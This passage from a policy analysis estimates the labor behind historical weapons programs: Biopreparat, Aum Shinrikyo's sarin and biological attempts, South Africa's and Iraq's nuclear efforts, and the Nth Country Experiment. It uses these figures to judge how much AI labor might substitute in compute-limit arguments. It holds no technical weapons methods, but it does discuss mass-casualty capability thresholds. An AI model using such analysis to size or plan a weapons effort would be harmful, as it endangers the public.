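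Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers would be 28% of a staff of 32,000 or 23% of a staff of 40,000. In the Manhattan Project, scientists supplied about 7% of the labor, or about 16% with an allowance for engineers, managers and office staff. The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the Biopreparat figure apparently excludes managers and clerks. Biopreparat still had a clearly higher proportion of scientific staff, as one would expect if biological weapons need less heavy industry than nuclear ones, as Shulman suggested.

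If only scientific staff count, the share of cognitive labor was below 23% to 28%, because many of them spent their days in laboratories. Tucker notes that scientists with doctorates were a minority and that technicians also acquired sensitive knowledge. Counting planners, managers and office staff would raise the share.

Under the same two growth assumptions, the 9,000 scientists and engineers supplied 81,000 to 162,000 person-years. If half of their work was on weapons, the range is about 40,000 to 81,000, or roughly three to five times the 15,000 person-years that scientists supplied to the Manhattan Project. The 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts supplied 9,000 to 36,000 person-years under these assumptions. A benchmark for Biopreparat's expert labor can therefore vary by a factor of nine or more, depending on who counts as an expert and how fast the staff grew.

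### What the labor produced

Alibek told Congress that the Soviet program had become by far the most sophisticated in the world. It was certainly the largest. Leitenberg reports that by 1990 it had tested 13 agents and systems to deliver them, and that it had at least seven or eight standby plants. Together these could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. If a mass-casualty capability means the ability to kill many thousands of people in one attack, the Soviet Union almost certainly had one.

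The main purpose of the expansion, however, was to use genetic engineering to make new agents that would be more useful to the military than natural ones. The program largely failed to do this. According to Leitenberg, the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of older, unmodified types. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs at George Mason University, similarly argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) that the work on engineered agents never got past an exploratory stage.

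The gains look modest compared with those of the earlier, much smaller program. Zilinskas lists nine agents from that period. If the 13 agents of 1990 include those nine, tens of thousands of people added four agents in two decades.

The program's reach was also limited. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems could not have hit the continental United States apart from Alaska, and found no evidence of a long-range missile warhead that others had reported. Alibek said that Soviet doctrine assigned some biological weapons to distant targets, including the United States, but this doesn't show that the program had working weapons for those targets. The later history is more cautious than Alibek about what the program achieved, but the two agree on how many people it employed.

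Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites an estimated investment of $35 billion over the program's roughly 60 years. The Manhattan Project spent a similar amount by August 1945, $30 billion in 2016 dollars, but the comparison is rough because the two figures may use different price levels.

### Why so many scientists achieved so little

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague recorded an oral history of the American and Soviet programs, interviewing scientists, technicians, managers and administrators in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that expertise was harder to obtain than materials or equipment, and that how a program organizes its people largely determines whether it can create and use that expertise. She titled her chapter on the Soviet program "failed integration".

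Her explanation starts with secrecy. The Soviet authorities decided against direct links between the program's parts to limit what each person knew about it. People often couldn't know that someone at another site had already solved their problem, or whom to ask. The work had to pass from research to development to production, and groups that barely communicated struggled with these handovers.

Politics made this worse. Leaders set goals that the scientists could not meet, pressed them to skip stages, and sometimes chose people for loyalty over competence. Because the penalties for failure were harsh, some staff reported false results. Managers in such a program could receive good news for years without any real progress.

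New staff also took a long time to become useful. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes Vector, a Biopreparat institute in Siberia that recruited leading virologists from the local university. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from specialists at another Soviet facility. That is more than a quarter of Biopreparat's 18 years. A headcount includes people who are still learning as well as those doing productive work. The Vector case also shows that sites cooperated when the authorities wanted them to, so the compartments were not completely sealed.

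Much of the knowledge existed only in people's heads or a team's habits, and it was lost when people left. In the late 1930s, Stalin's police had killed or imprisoned many microbiologists, including the program's founder. From the 1930s until 1964, the government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and scientists could not openly teach or practice it. As a result, Zilinskas writes, most Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s did not understand molecular biology, which the new program depended on.

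The best-documented departures came too late to explain the poor results before 1990. Vector lost an estimated 3,500 people between the late 1980s and 1994, and another major institute, at Obolensk, lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28% of its scientists with doctorates. Tucker reports that some directors dismissed junior scientists and technicians to keep their top people, which suggests whom they considered essential.

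Some of the staff may not have been very interested in weapons. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Ovchinnikov was not, and that he used the program to gain power and direct money to researchers he favored. He is often quoted, perhaps wrongly, as saying that the Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." If the system worked that way, part of the program's budget and staff went toward rebuilding Soviet biology after Lysenko.

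The oral history is limited as evidence because the interviews took place about two decades after the Soviet program ended, and people who worked for a failed program may prefer to blame its managers. The Soviet Union also ran only one program of this kind, so we cannot observe how its scientists would have done under better management. The American program is the closest comparison, and it weakens the case against secrecy in particular. It was legal for most purposes at the time and could recruit from leading universities, yet its scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough. After 27 years and about $700 million, the program had only a small arsenal, so part of the difficulty evidently lay in the work itself.

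### What low output implies for the headcount

The figure of 9,000 scientists and engineers overstates the labor required for what the Soviet Union achieved, whether poor organization wasted much of the staff's time or, as Shulman believes, the main problem was poor tools. A better-run or better-equipped program could have achieved the same results with fewer people.

The headcount is much less informative about what the Soviet Union failed to achieve. Biopreparat had enough labor to maintain stockpiles of older agents and build the capacity to make more, but not enough, under the conditions of the time, to field engineered ones. Under better conditions, fielding them might have taken more or fewer than 9,000 workers, or no number might have been enough if the science was not ready. The staff size of a failed effort is therefore a poor guide to how much labor success would require.

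There is a good argument against discounting the Soviet headcount for waste. A secret program has to limit what its staff know and choose people it can trust, and both requirements slow the work down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said in the interview that these barriers affect covert nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, and biological ones most. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she found the same constraints in small programs, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. On this reading, a future group that also had to hide would have the same waste, and the Soviet headcount would be a fair guide to the staff it needs.

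The podcast's host said that most of the governments and groups that have tried to build these weapons were corrupt, autocratic or fanatical, so their failures might reflect bad management that a more competent group could avoid. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that even competent scientists would face demands for loyalty, because leaders who fear exposure promote people they trust.

Both sides are partly right, because the Soviet program's inefficiencies had different causes. Compartments and loyalty tests came from the need for secrecy, and any group that breaks the law would face some version of them, although a group of 50 people has far fewer sites to keep apart than an organization of 40,000. Lysenko's damage to Soviet genetics, the standby factories for a world war and the competition for state funding came from the Soviet system, and a small group today would face none of them. If AI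 copies did much of the cognitive work, the group also wouldn't have to hide its plans from thousands of employees, though the copies would still have to coordinate with one another and with the people in the laboratory.

No one has measured how much of the waste belongs in each category, so both halving Biopreparat's headcount to allow for inefficiency and leaving it unchanged are guesses.

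## Aum Shinrikyo: a small team and limited results

Aum Shinrikyo also worked in secret, with a weapons staff perhaps hundreds of times smaller than Biopreparat's. Some writers cite it as evidence that a few trained people can do a lot, while others point to how little it achieved despite its money and determination.

The group began as a yoga circle that Chizuo Matsumoto, who later called himself Shoko Asahara, founded in Tokyo in 1984. Asahara first predicted an apocalypse that his followers would help prevent, and later one that only they would survive. Members killed a follower who wanted to leave in early 1989, and that autumn they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and other leaders ran for parliament in February 1990, and all lost. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the nonproliferation researcher Philipp Bleek argues that this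 defeat shifted the group's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it. Asahara announced in April 1990 that the group would arm itself.

### Members, money and scientists

Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), puts the group's membership at 11,400 at the time of the March 1995 subway attack. About 10,000 were lay members and about 1,400 were renunciants, who had given up ordinary life to live in the group. Estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide include a large following in Russia, but Japanese citizens held all the highest positions. The number of renunciants is the best guide to how many people the leaders could put to work full time.

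The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites Japanese government estimates that the group had more than 100 billion yen in assets, or about $1 billion (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995). Members who wanted to advance spiritually had to hand over everything they owned. The group also ran computer shops and restaurants, sold religious goods at high prices, and extorted money from towns that didn't want it as a neighbor.

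Asahara organized his followers into 24 bodies modeled on the Japanese government. The ministry of science and technology reportedly had over 300 members, including some skilled scientists. Its head, Hideo Murai, had studied physics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya, who reportedly confessed to leading the sarin team, held a master's degree in organic chemistry. He reportedly joined because the group had better research facilities than his university. Seiichi Endo, a virologist, ran a separate health ministry responsible for chemical and biological weapons research, so ministry membership doesn't show who worked on what.

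### Counting the sarin team

None of these figures is a count of the people who worked on sarin. Estimates of that number range from a few chemists to a staff of 80–100. The higher figure is often repeated but unconfirmed, and the group left no known payroll records comparable to the Manhattan District's.

| Who is counted | Headcount | Problem with using it for the sarin effort |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chemists | A few | Leaves out everyone who built or ran the plant |
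| Inner circle who carried out crimes | About 12 | Includes attackers who were not scientists |
| Chemical weapons staff | 80 to 100 | Unconfirmed, and includes builders and helpers |
| Ministry of science and technology | Over 300 | The ministry had other projects |
| Renunciants | About 1,400 | Most probably had nothing to do with weapons |

Plant builders and helpers account for most of the gap between a few people and 100. Two former members told Senate investigators that the group had recruited working-class followers specifically to help build its factories. Bleek found that ordinary members also staffed the weapons plants, often without knowing what the plants were for. A count of labor should include these people even though they didn't know how to make a weapon.

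The smaller figure is closer to the program's cognitive labor, but it is still too low because people other than chemists also did such work. Kiyohide Hayakawa, an architect by training who ran the construction ministry, was in charge of acquiring land, buildings and equipment. That work is mostly planning and negotiation, and a group without someone like him would have needed another way to do it.

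The larger figure is closer to what the group needed to turn the chemists' knowledge into a weapon. A few chemists working alone would have had no plant, no money and no one to do the manual work. Aum supplied all of these, partly through followers who worked out of religious devotion. Describing the sarin effort as the work of a small team leaves out the 1,400 renunciants and the billion dollars behind it.

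### Duration, spending and person-years

The whole weapons program lasted almost five years, from April 1990 to March 1995, with interruptions. The group was building chemical weapons facilities in the fall of 1990 but dismantled them before that effort ended. It restarted its biological program in 1992. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, the group turned to chemical weapons after its biological attacks failed, though Bleek says it pursued both in parallel for a time. It is reasonable to assume that the main chemical effort lasted about two years, from 1993 to early 1995.

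Five chemists working for two years would have supplied 10 person-years of labor. A staff of 100 would have supplied 200 over the same period, or 100 if it had grown steadily from zero. The labor estimate therefore varies by a factor of 10 to 20, depending mostly on whether it includes the helpers.

Even the highest of these figures is less than a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's 220,000 person-years and about 1/400 of the lowest estimate for Biopreparat's scientists and engineers, 81,000 person-years. The uncertainty about Aum's staff, a factor of 10 to 20, is small next to these differences, but it would change any conversion into AI copies by the same factor.

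Spending is harder to estimate. Bleek says only that the group had millions of dollars, was willing to spend them on unconventional weapons, and built substantial infrastructure. Its total wealth is a poor guide to its weapons spending. In 1995 the Japanese press reported that the group had paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years, but nearly all of it went to computer companies, and most of it paid for computers and parts for a business the group ran.

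A $50 million weapons program would have used about 5% of the group's assets, so money probably did not limit the results, although it might limit a group with ordinary means.

### What the attacks did

On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to try to kill judges hearing a case against the group. Eight people died. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts about 140 injured, but this includes only people the government had recognized as victims for benefit payments by March 2010. Wider counts exceed 500.

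On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains on three lines that all led to the government district. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, by the same official method of counting. A fourteenth victim died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness, bringing the death toll of the two attacks to 22. Older accounts give lower totals because some victims died years later.

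The group also tried to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents. Bleek writes that these attempts consistently failed, but the ministry's chronology lists one killing with a different nerve agent, that of an office worker in December 1994.

The biological program caused no known deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing a 1998 *New York Times* investigation, counts at least nine attempted biological attacks, all of which failed. The intended targets included the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody seems to have become ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves, and at the time the authorities did not realize that the attacks had happened.

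These results fell far short of the group's goal of bringing on the apocalypse. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that the group's plant could have made thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. That is an estimate of capacity rather than output. As with the Soviet standby factories, a plant's capacity doesn't show that its staff could have used it as planned.

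### Talent, leadership and impatience

The most detailed study of the group's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A second edition in 2012 added new analysis. The team, led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, corresponded with former leaders of the group and interviewed them, including some in prison awaiting execution.

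Before this study, apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological program, because Japanese investigators were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and the interviewees had reasons to shift blame. Japan has since executed 13 senior members, including Asahara, so researchers can no longer question them. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project and his study draws on the same interviews, so his agreement with Danzig is not independent confirmation.

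Both studies found that the group had less relevant talent than its members' degrees suggest. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that laboratory biology needs "a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can rely more on written knowledge. Endo had trained in a different branch of biology from the one he was trying to work in. Bleek says the group lacked tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and personal teaching and which written instructions don't fully convey. A ministry with 300 members and several impressive graduates could therefore have almost nobody with the experience a particular project required.

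Bleek also thinks the biological program faced several separate obstacles, and that if any one had been removed, the others would probably still have stopped the group. It is therefore hard to say how much additional expert labor would have helped, and one more specialist might have changed very little.

The leaders made some of the difficulties worse. Senior members took part in the daily work of the weapons programs, even driving the trucks. This kept the secret within a small circle, but these members often exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, much as some Soviet staff had reported false results to avoid punishment. Asahara also decided what to pursue. Bleek found no outside event that explained why the group revived its biological program in 1992 and attributes the decision to Asahara's whims.

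*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* goes further and suggests that cults may be the organizations least suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere harms scientific judgment. That is plausible, but being a cult also helped the group. It had free labor and donated wealth, and it had little trouble keeping its core staff because members of the inner circle had taken part in serious crimes, which made it hard for them to leave. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, spent much of its effort replacing people who resigned.

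The group was impatient as well. Some members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine. Others bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium. The group was also interested in plasma guns and in giant mirrors that would orbit the Earth. Police alleged that more than 100 members had worked on copying a Soviet assault rifle, as many as the highest common estimate for the chemical program. Bleek writes that short attention spans and too little interest in technical problems hampered the group's efforts to buy military equipment and, later, its biological work.

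Yet Danzig was struck by how often the group returned to biological weapons after failing. It was persistent about its goal but impatient with the work, so it kept starting again without mastering the previous step. Five years of effort by such a group achieve much less than five years of steady work, a difference that a count of person-years doesn't capture.

Bleek concludes that the group's troubles had as much to do with its bungling as with the difficulty of biological weapons, and that a later group might do better. Asahara was more pessimistic about biological weapons, and came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

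### Freedom from police attention

Danzig and colleagues call the police pursuit of the group "remarkably lax". After neighbors of one of its buildings complained in 1993, the police visited and collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack. *The lessons learned from the Tokyo subway sarin gas terrorist attack* argues that the police failed because their leaders had not told the intelligence department what to look for, not because they lacked the ability to collect or analyze intelligence.

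Occasional police action badly damaged the weapons programs. In the fall of 1990 the police arrested three leaders for fraud in a land purchase, unaware that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the same land. The group took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, losing much of its early work. Danzig regards this kind of paranoia as an important source of disruption in such programs.

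A planned police raid also influenced the timing of the final attack. Aum had recruited members of Japan's armed forces, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that some of them warned the group that the raid was planned for 20 March 1995. The group attacked the subway that day. Police raided its facilities two days later and ended the program.

The authorities mostly left Aum alone, so a group under closer watch might need more people or time to achieve as much. But Aum rushed the subway attack under threat of a police raid, so the death toll may understate what the same staff could have done with a few more months. We don't know which effect is larger.

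### Does the case count as a success?

Aum's program is most commonly seen as a success. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) calls Aum the first terrorist group to use chemical weapons successfully, and treats its ability to make large quantities of toxins independently as proof that a group like this can obtain such weapons. Aum attacked a capital city and injured thousands of people with a weapon that few states had ever used. On this reading, 200 person-years or fewer were enough, and a better-run group could have succeeded with less because Aum wasted so much effort.

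The opposite reading is that about 100 people failed to achieve what the group wanted. Aum had about $1 billion, 1,400 full-time followers, perhaps 100 people working on chemical weapons, and five years in which the police mostly ignored it. Its two sarin attacks killed 22 people, and its biological attacks, of which there were at least nine, killed no one.

The two sarin attacks fall on different sides of some possible thresholds for a mass-casualty capability.

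| Threshold for a single attack | Matsumoto, 1994 | Tokyo subway, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 deaths | No | Yes |
| At least 100 deaths | No | No |
| At least 100 injuries | Yes | Yes |
| At least 1,000 injuries | No | Yes |

The injury thresholds deserve less weight than they seem to, because the official count includes both people who recovered quickly and people who never recovered. But under a definition that ignores injuries, the subway attack would count as a minor event, even though it affected thousands of commuters in one morning.

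The second reading fits the purpose of this benchmark better. An AI catastrophe would have to be far worse than an attack that killed about a dozen people to justify strict limits on computing power, and Aum never came close to causing harm on that scale. Its headcount can show roughly how much labor went into a lethal attack by a well-funded group, but it isn't an upper limit on the labor needed to kill thousands of people, because Aum never killed that many.

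Aum's failure cannot set a lower limit on headcount either, for the same reason that Biopreparat's failure to field engineered agents could not. The group failed for many reasons besides the size of its staff, and it could have added hundreds of renunciants if labor had been the problem. Another 100 untrained followers would have done little for a program that lacked the right specialists and whose leaders misreported their progress.

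Aum's influence on policy has been much greater than one case can justify. Reader (2012) shows in *Globally Aum* that the group became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism and still featured in counterterrorism debates and military training manuals after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bleek counts only two known cases, including Aum, of non-state groups trying to make and spread biological weapons of the kind Aum attempted. With so few cases, an analyst can't tell whether 100 people is a typical or an unusually large staff for such a group, and Aum, as the most famous case, is the most likely to set expectations.

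## Why a program's staff is not the minimum it needed

The first premise of the argument from headcounts to chips is that a program's staff shows how much labor the capability required. The labor required is the smallest staff that could have reached the same result with the same tools, money, time and published science. Nobody has ever observed that minimum. If a program succeeds with 1,000 people, the minimum was 1,000 or fewer, and it could have been 900 or 50. If a program fails with 1,000 people, the failure shows that the minimum was higher only if the program had everything else it needed, including adequate management and equipment, which is hard to establish for any real program.

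A success therefore gives an upper limit on the labor needed under that program's conditions, and a failure usually gives no limit. Restricting computing power to prevent a catastrophe protects people only if nobody could do the work with the computing power still allowed. Showing this requires a lower limit on the labor needed, but historical programs mostly provide upper limits.

### Why the first program uses more labor

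The Manhattan Project's 220,000 person-years are an upper limit from a program that had unusual reasons to use a lot of labor. Its scientists weren't sure that a bomb was possible, and the Army paid for several production processes at once because it had no time to try them one at a time. A later program can start from what the Manhattan Project's scientists learned.

Many analysts therefore expected nuclear programs to become steadily easier. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would be able to make bombs without great difficulty. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans found that later programs instead succeeded less often and took longer. All seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that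 started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years.

Hymans attributes most of this slowdown to management. The early projects, even Stalin's, left physicists considerable professional independence. Leaders of later projects tended to rely on fear and rewards, and their staff learned to avoid responsibility and shift blame. He thinks money explains less, because China's program did fairly well despite poverty and famine, while Iraq's and Libya's failed despite oil wealth. He also doubts that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explains the trend, because its controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, some 20 years after the slowdown began.

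Ten projects are too few to separate the effects of bad management from those of weak industry, export controls and foreign pressure. But the record shows that the labor a program needs and the labor it uses can move in opposite directions. Published science may have reduced the labor needed since 1945 while poor organization increased the labor used.

### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa built nuclear weapons with a very small staff. *Out of (South) Africa* (Horton 1999), a study for a US Air Force research institute, reports that the program involved about 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at once. The prime minister authorized work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, officially for peaceful uses, and the first device with a nuclear core was ready in 1979. The state arms company then took over. In the early 1980s it employed about 100 people at its weapons plant, of whom only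 about 35 built weapons. By 1989 the plant had about 300 staff, roughly half of whom worked on weapons production. The program ended with six completed weapons, none of which South Africa had tested.

If the staff of the weapons plant grew steadily from 100 to 300 over eight years, it supplied about 1,600 person-years. If 300 people had worked there for ten years, the total would be 3,000. Either figure is less than 2% of the Manhattan Project's total.

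South Africa's count, however, probably leaves out the people who ran its uranium enrichment plant, because the peak of 300 for the whole program is the same as the number at the weapons plant alone in 1989. That omission would make the program look smaller next to the American one, where enrichment was the largest part of the effort. The cost estimates have a similar problem. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, put the total at under 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the time he was writing. Horton reports other estimates of about 7 billion rand, based on the corporation's whole budget. The estimates differ mostly in what they include, and the government destroyed nearly all the program's files.

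A US study from the 1960s, discussed below, assumed that a small country's plant for making bomb material would employ several hundred people. As a rough correction, if South Africa's enrichment plant employed 300 to 500 people for ten years, that would add 3,000 to 5,000 person-years, bringing the total to roughly 5,000 to 8,000. This total is still under 4% of the American figure, though it leaves out construction.

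Iraq's nuclear program was far larger and produced no bomb. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay estimated from inspections after the Gulf War that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They valued the equipment and personnel used between 1981 and 1991 at $5 billion to $10 billion. Soon after the war, officials and private experts quoted in *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* put the total at 10,000 or more scientists, technicians and other workers. These estimates are roughly 30 to 90 times South Africa's recorded peak. Over ten years, a staff that grew steadily from zero to 10,000 would have supplied 50,000 person-years. A constant staff of 27,000 would have supplied 270,000, more than the Manhattan Project used.

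Hymans describes how the Iraqi program wasted this labor. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, ran it from the mid-1980s. He set impossible deadlines, made rival teams repeat work others had finished, and ordered changes of direction that made earlier results useless. In 1987 he asked one team leader how long an important machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid of Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the hurried machine broke on its first test. By the time of the Gulf War, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium.

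The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi program through archives and fieldwork, disagrees with Hymans about how close it came to a weapon. She wrote in War on the Rocks that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If she is right, Iraq had enough staff but ran out of time. More people would also have made little difference if, as Hymans argues, the program was already collapsing, so neither account suggests that 27,000 people were too few.

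Stumpf used the same contrast to warn that Iraq's vast program could make the bomb look too expensive for most countries, when South Africa had shown otherwise. He is right that South Africa's program sets an upper limit on the resources needed, but only for countries with similar advantages. South Africa was a major uranium producer with an established industry. The United States had supplied it with a research reactor and trained more than 90 of its scientists and technicians.

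### Three physicists and a paper bomb

The smallest headcount in the nuclear record comes from an exercise called the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, one of the two main American weapons design centers, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. The name came from officials' worry about which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb.

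Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the experiment. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They finished their design in late 1966 after three person-years of work. The laboratory's weapons designers judged that a bomb built to the design would have worked, with a force similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

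Three person-years is a tiny fraction of the roughly 4,000 that contractor staff could have supplied at Los Alamos, but the two groups had different jobs. The Los Alamos staff had to run experiments and make parts and finished bombs as well as produce a design. The Livermore physicists pointed out that they knew a bomb could be built and could read two decades of published research on the relevant physics. In effect, they used the results of earlier labor without repeating it.

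The three physicists were also more capable than most. When someone asked after a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, suggested not, because Livermore selected its staff strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Even so, the task required less than the three person-years they spent on it. The team chose the more interesting of two types of weapon and admitted that it could have finished a design for the other type much sooner.

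The Nth Country Experiment tested only whether a small group of physicists could design a bomb on paper. *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (Wellerstein, 2012) points out that this is nothing like producing the nuclear material, shaping the parts and assembling them safely. The physicists never handled any of these materials. The experiment's own estimates put the cost of a plant to produce the nuclear material at about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people.

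The experiment is good evidence that a few capable people can do one cognitive task, weapon design, once the science is public. This suggests that the Manhattan Project's 15,000 person-years of scientific labor greatly overstate the design work a later program would need. Most of the project's labor went into building and running plants, and the experiment provides no evidence about that work.

### Biological programs, and one person in 2001

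The American biological weapons program had a peak wartime staff of nearly 3,900 at four sites. George Merck, who had overseen the program, wrote in *Report to the Secretary of War* (1946) that this staff consisted of about 2,800 people from the Army, nearly 1,000 from the Navy and nearly 100 civilians. He also reported that the program developed methods for mass-producing biological agents but that the United States never accumulated large stocks of them.

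The program's small output is weak evidence of whether 3,900 people were enough to build an arsenal, because the government had forbidden producing agents in quantity without the Secretary of War's specific approval. Merck thought that many countries, large and small, could develop such weapons without vast spending or huge factories. The American program's slow progress after the war, when it had the time and permission to build an arsenal, is better evidence that building one was difficult.

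Iraq's biological program seems to have begun with far fewer people. According to UNMOVIC (2005), the United Nations body that inspected Iraq before the 2003 invasion, military interest dates from 1983, but practical work started only in 1985, with "a small biological group". A timeline in the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* suggests that the earlier effort ended badly, with the government jailing four senior managers in 1984 for making too little progress. The later effort got further. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) describes how UN inspectors forced Iraq to admit in the 1990s that it had made biological agents and put them into weapons.

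There is no good figure for the later staff of Iraq's biological weapons program. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, called a body of trained scientists the cornerstone of the program. It contrasted this with nuclear and chemical programs, which need vast facilities. Trained people are harder to count than factories, and a small group with years of experience may achieve more than a larger one that has just started.

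The extreme case is a single person. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biological defense institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess Ivins's guilt, and the FBI's case also relied on ordinary detective work.

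The FBI concluded that one man sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He was an expert on the organism who had spent much of his career in a government laboratory, so a headcount of one leaves out the colleagues, equipment and training that his employer had paid for. If the FBI was wrong, nobody knows how many people took part.

### Labor that headcounts leave out

Headcounts can also understate the labor a program needed. South Africa's headcount leaves out the American training its staff received and probably its own enrichment staff. Merck's figure for the American program leaves out the universities and private laboratories that did much of the early research, and the count for the Livermore experiment leaves out everyone who wrote the books and papers its physicists read. A future group that had to supply all of that labor itself would need far more than these headcounts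 show.

How much of this labor the group would have to supply depends on what kind it is. Published science can be used without repeating the research behind it. The physicists at Livermore did not have to rediscover fission, and neither would anyone else, so an analyst can leave that labor out. Leaving it out is even easier to justify for AI workers than for human ones, because AI models were trained on much of the published literature.

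Whether suppliers' labor counts toward the minimum depends partly on whether a group can buy the goods. A buyer needs no staff to reproduce that labor, because the price covers it. But a group that can't buy the goods, because sellers refuse or governments are watching, has to make them or go without. Buyers may also need skilled staff to assemble and run the equipment, which Libya lacked. Libya bought everything that the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan had to offer, but inspectors who arrived after Libya gave up its program in 2003 found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans cites a US government report that Libya had been unable to put the pieces together and make them work.

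The most important omission from a count of person-years is the time the staff spent acquiring their skills. The 90 South Africans who trained in the United States brought back skills that took years to learn, as did every experienced chemist, machinist and microbiologist in the other programs. Analysts estimating what a new group would need should therefore add training time for any skill the group can't hire, but not the work that produced the published science.

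Leaving people out of a headcount distorts the total much more for a small program than for a large one. A few hundred missing engineers would hardly change the Manhattan Project's total, but they would double South Africa's.

### Programs that nobody counted

Every headcount also comes from a program that became known. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* lists 17 countries that decisively pursued nuclear weapons, but warns that all such lists are "quite unreliable" because governments hide what they did. Outsiders learned of Syria's apparent project only in 2007. South Africa's became public in 1993, after the government had dismantled the weapons. If President de Klerk had kept the program secret, we might not know about the best example of a small successful program.

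The missing cases probably distort the sample. Large programs are easier to detect, because they need buildings, purchases and thousands of employees who might talk, so known state programs are probably larger than state programs in general. Small groups mostly become known by attacking someone or getting caught. Five people who tried to make a weapon, failed and gave up would leave little trace, so the small groups on record look more capable than small groups usually are. An analyst who takes South Africa as typical of states and Aum as typical of terrorist groups would probably overestimate both the size of state programs and the capability of terrorist groups, and these errors push estimates of labor needs in opposite directions.

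### The programs compared

The table below compares the main programs discussed so far. Person-years are estimates from staffing figures, except for the Livermore experiment, which recorded its own total. The Biopreparat figures cover all staff, including those who made medicines. Smithson counts about 30,000 Biopreparat staff as part of the weapons program, which conflicts with the roughly even split between weapons and medical work that FAS reported.

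| Program | Peak staff | Skilled staff | Person-years | Outcome | Confidence in the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 | 6,000–10,000 scientists | 220,000 | Working bombs, used in war | High for the total, low for scientists |
| Biopreparat | 30,000–40,000 | About 9,000 scientists and engineers | 270,000–720,000 | Large capacity with older agents, little success with new ones | Low |
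| Aum Shinrikyo, sarin | 80–100 | A few chemists | 10–200 | 22 deaths in two attacks | Low |
| South Africa, nuclear | 300, probably without enrichment staff | About 150 on weapons production in 1989 | 1,600–3,000, or perhaps 5,000–8,000 with enrichment | Six weapons, never tested | Medium |
| Iraq, nuclear | 10,000–27,000 | About 7,000 scientists | 50,000–270,000 | No bomb before war intervened | Low |
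| Iraq, biological | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weapons made, never used | None |
| United States, biological, 1943–45 | 3,900 | Unknown | 4,500–9,000 | Research and pilot production, no large stocks | High for the peak |
| Nth Country Experiment | 2–3 | 2–3 physicists | 3 | Paper design only | High |
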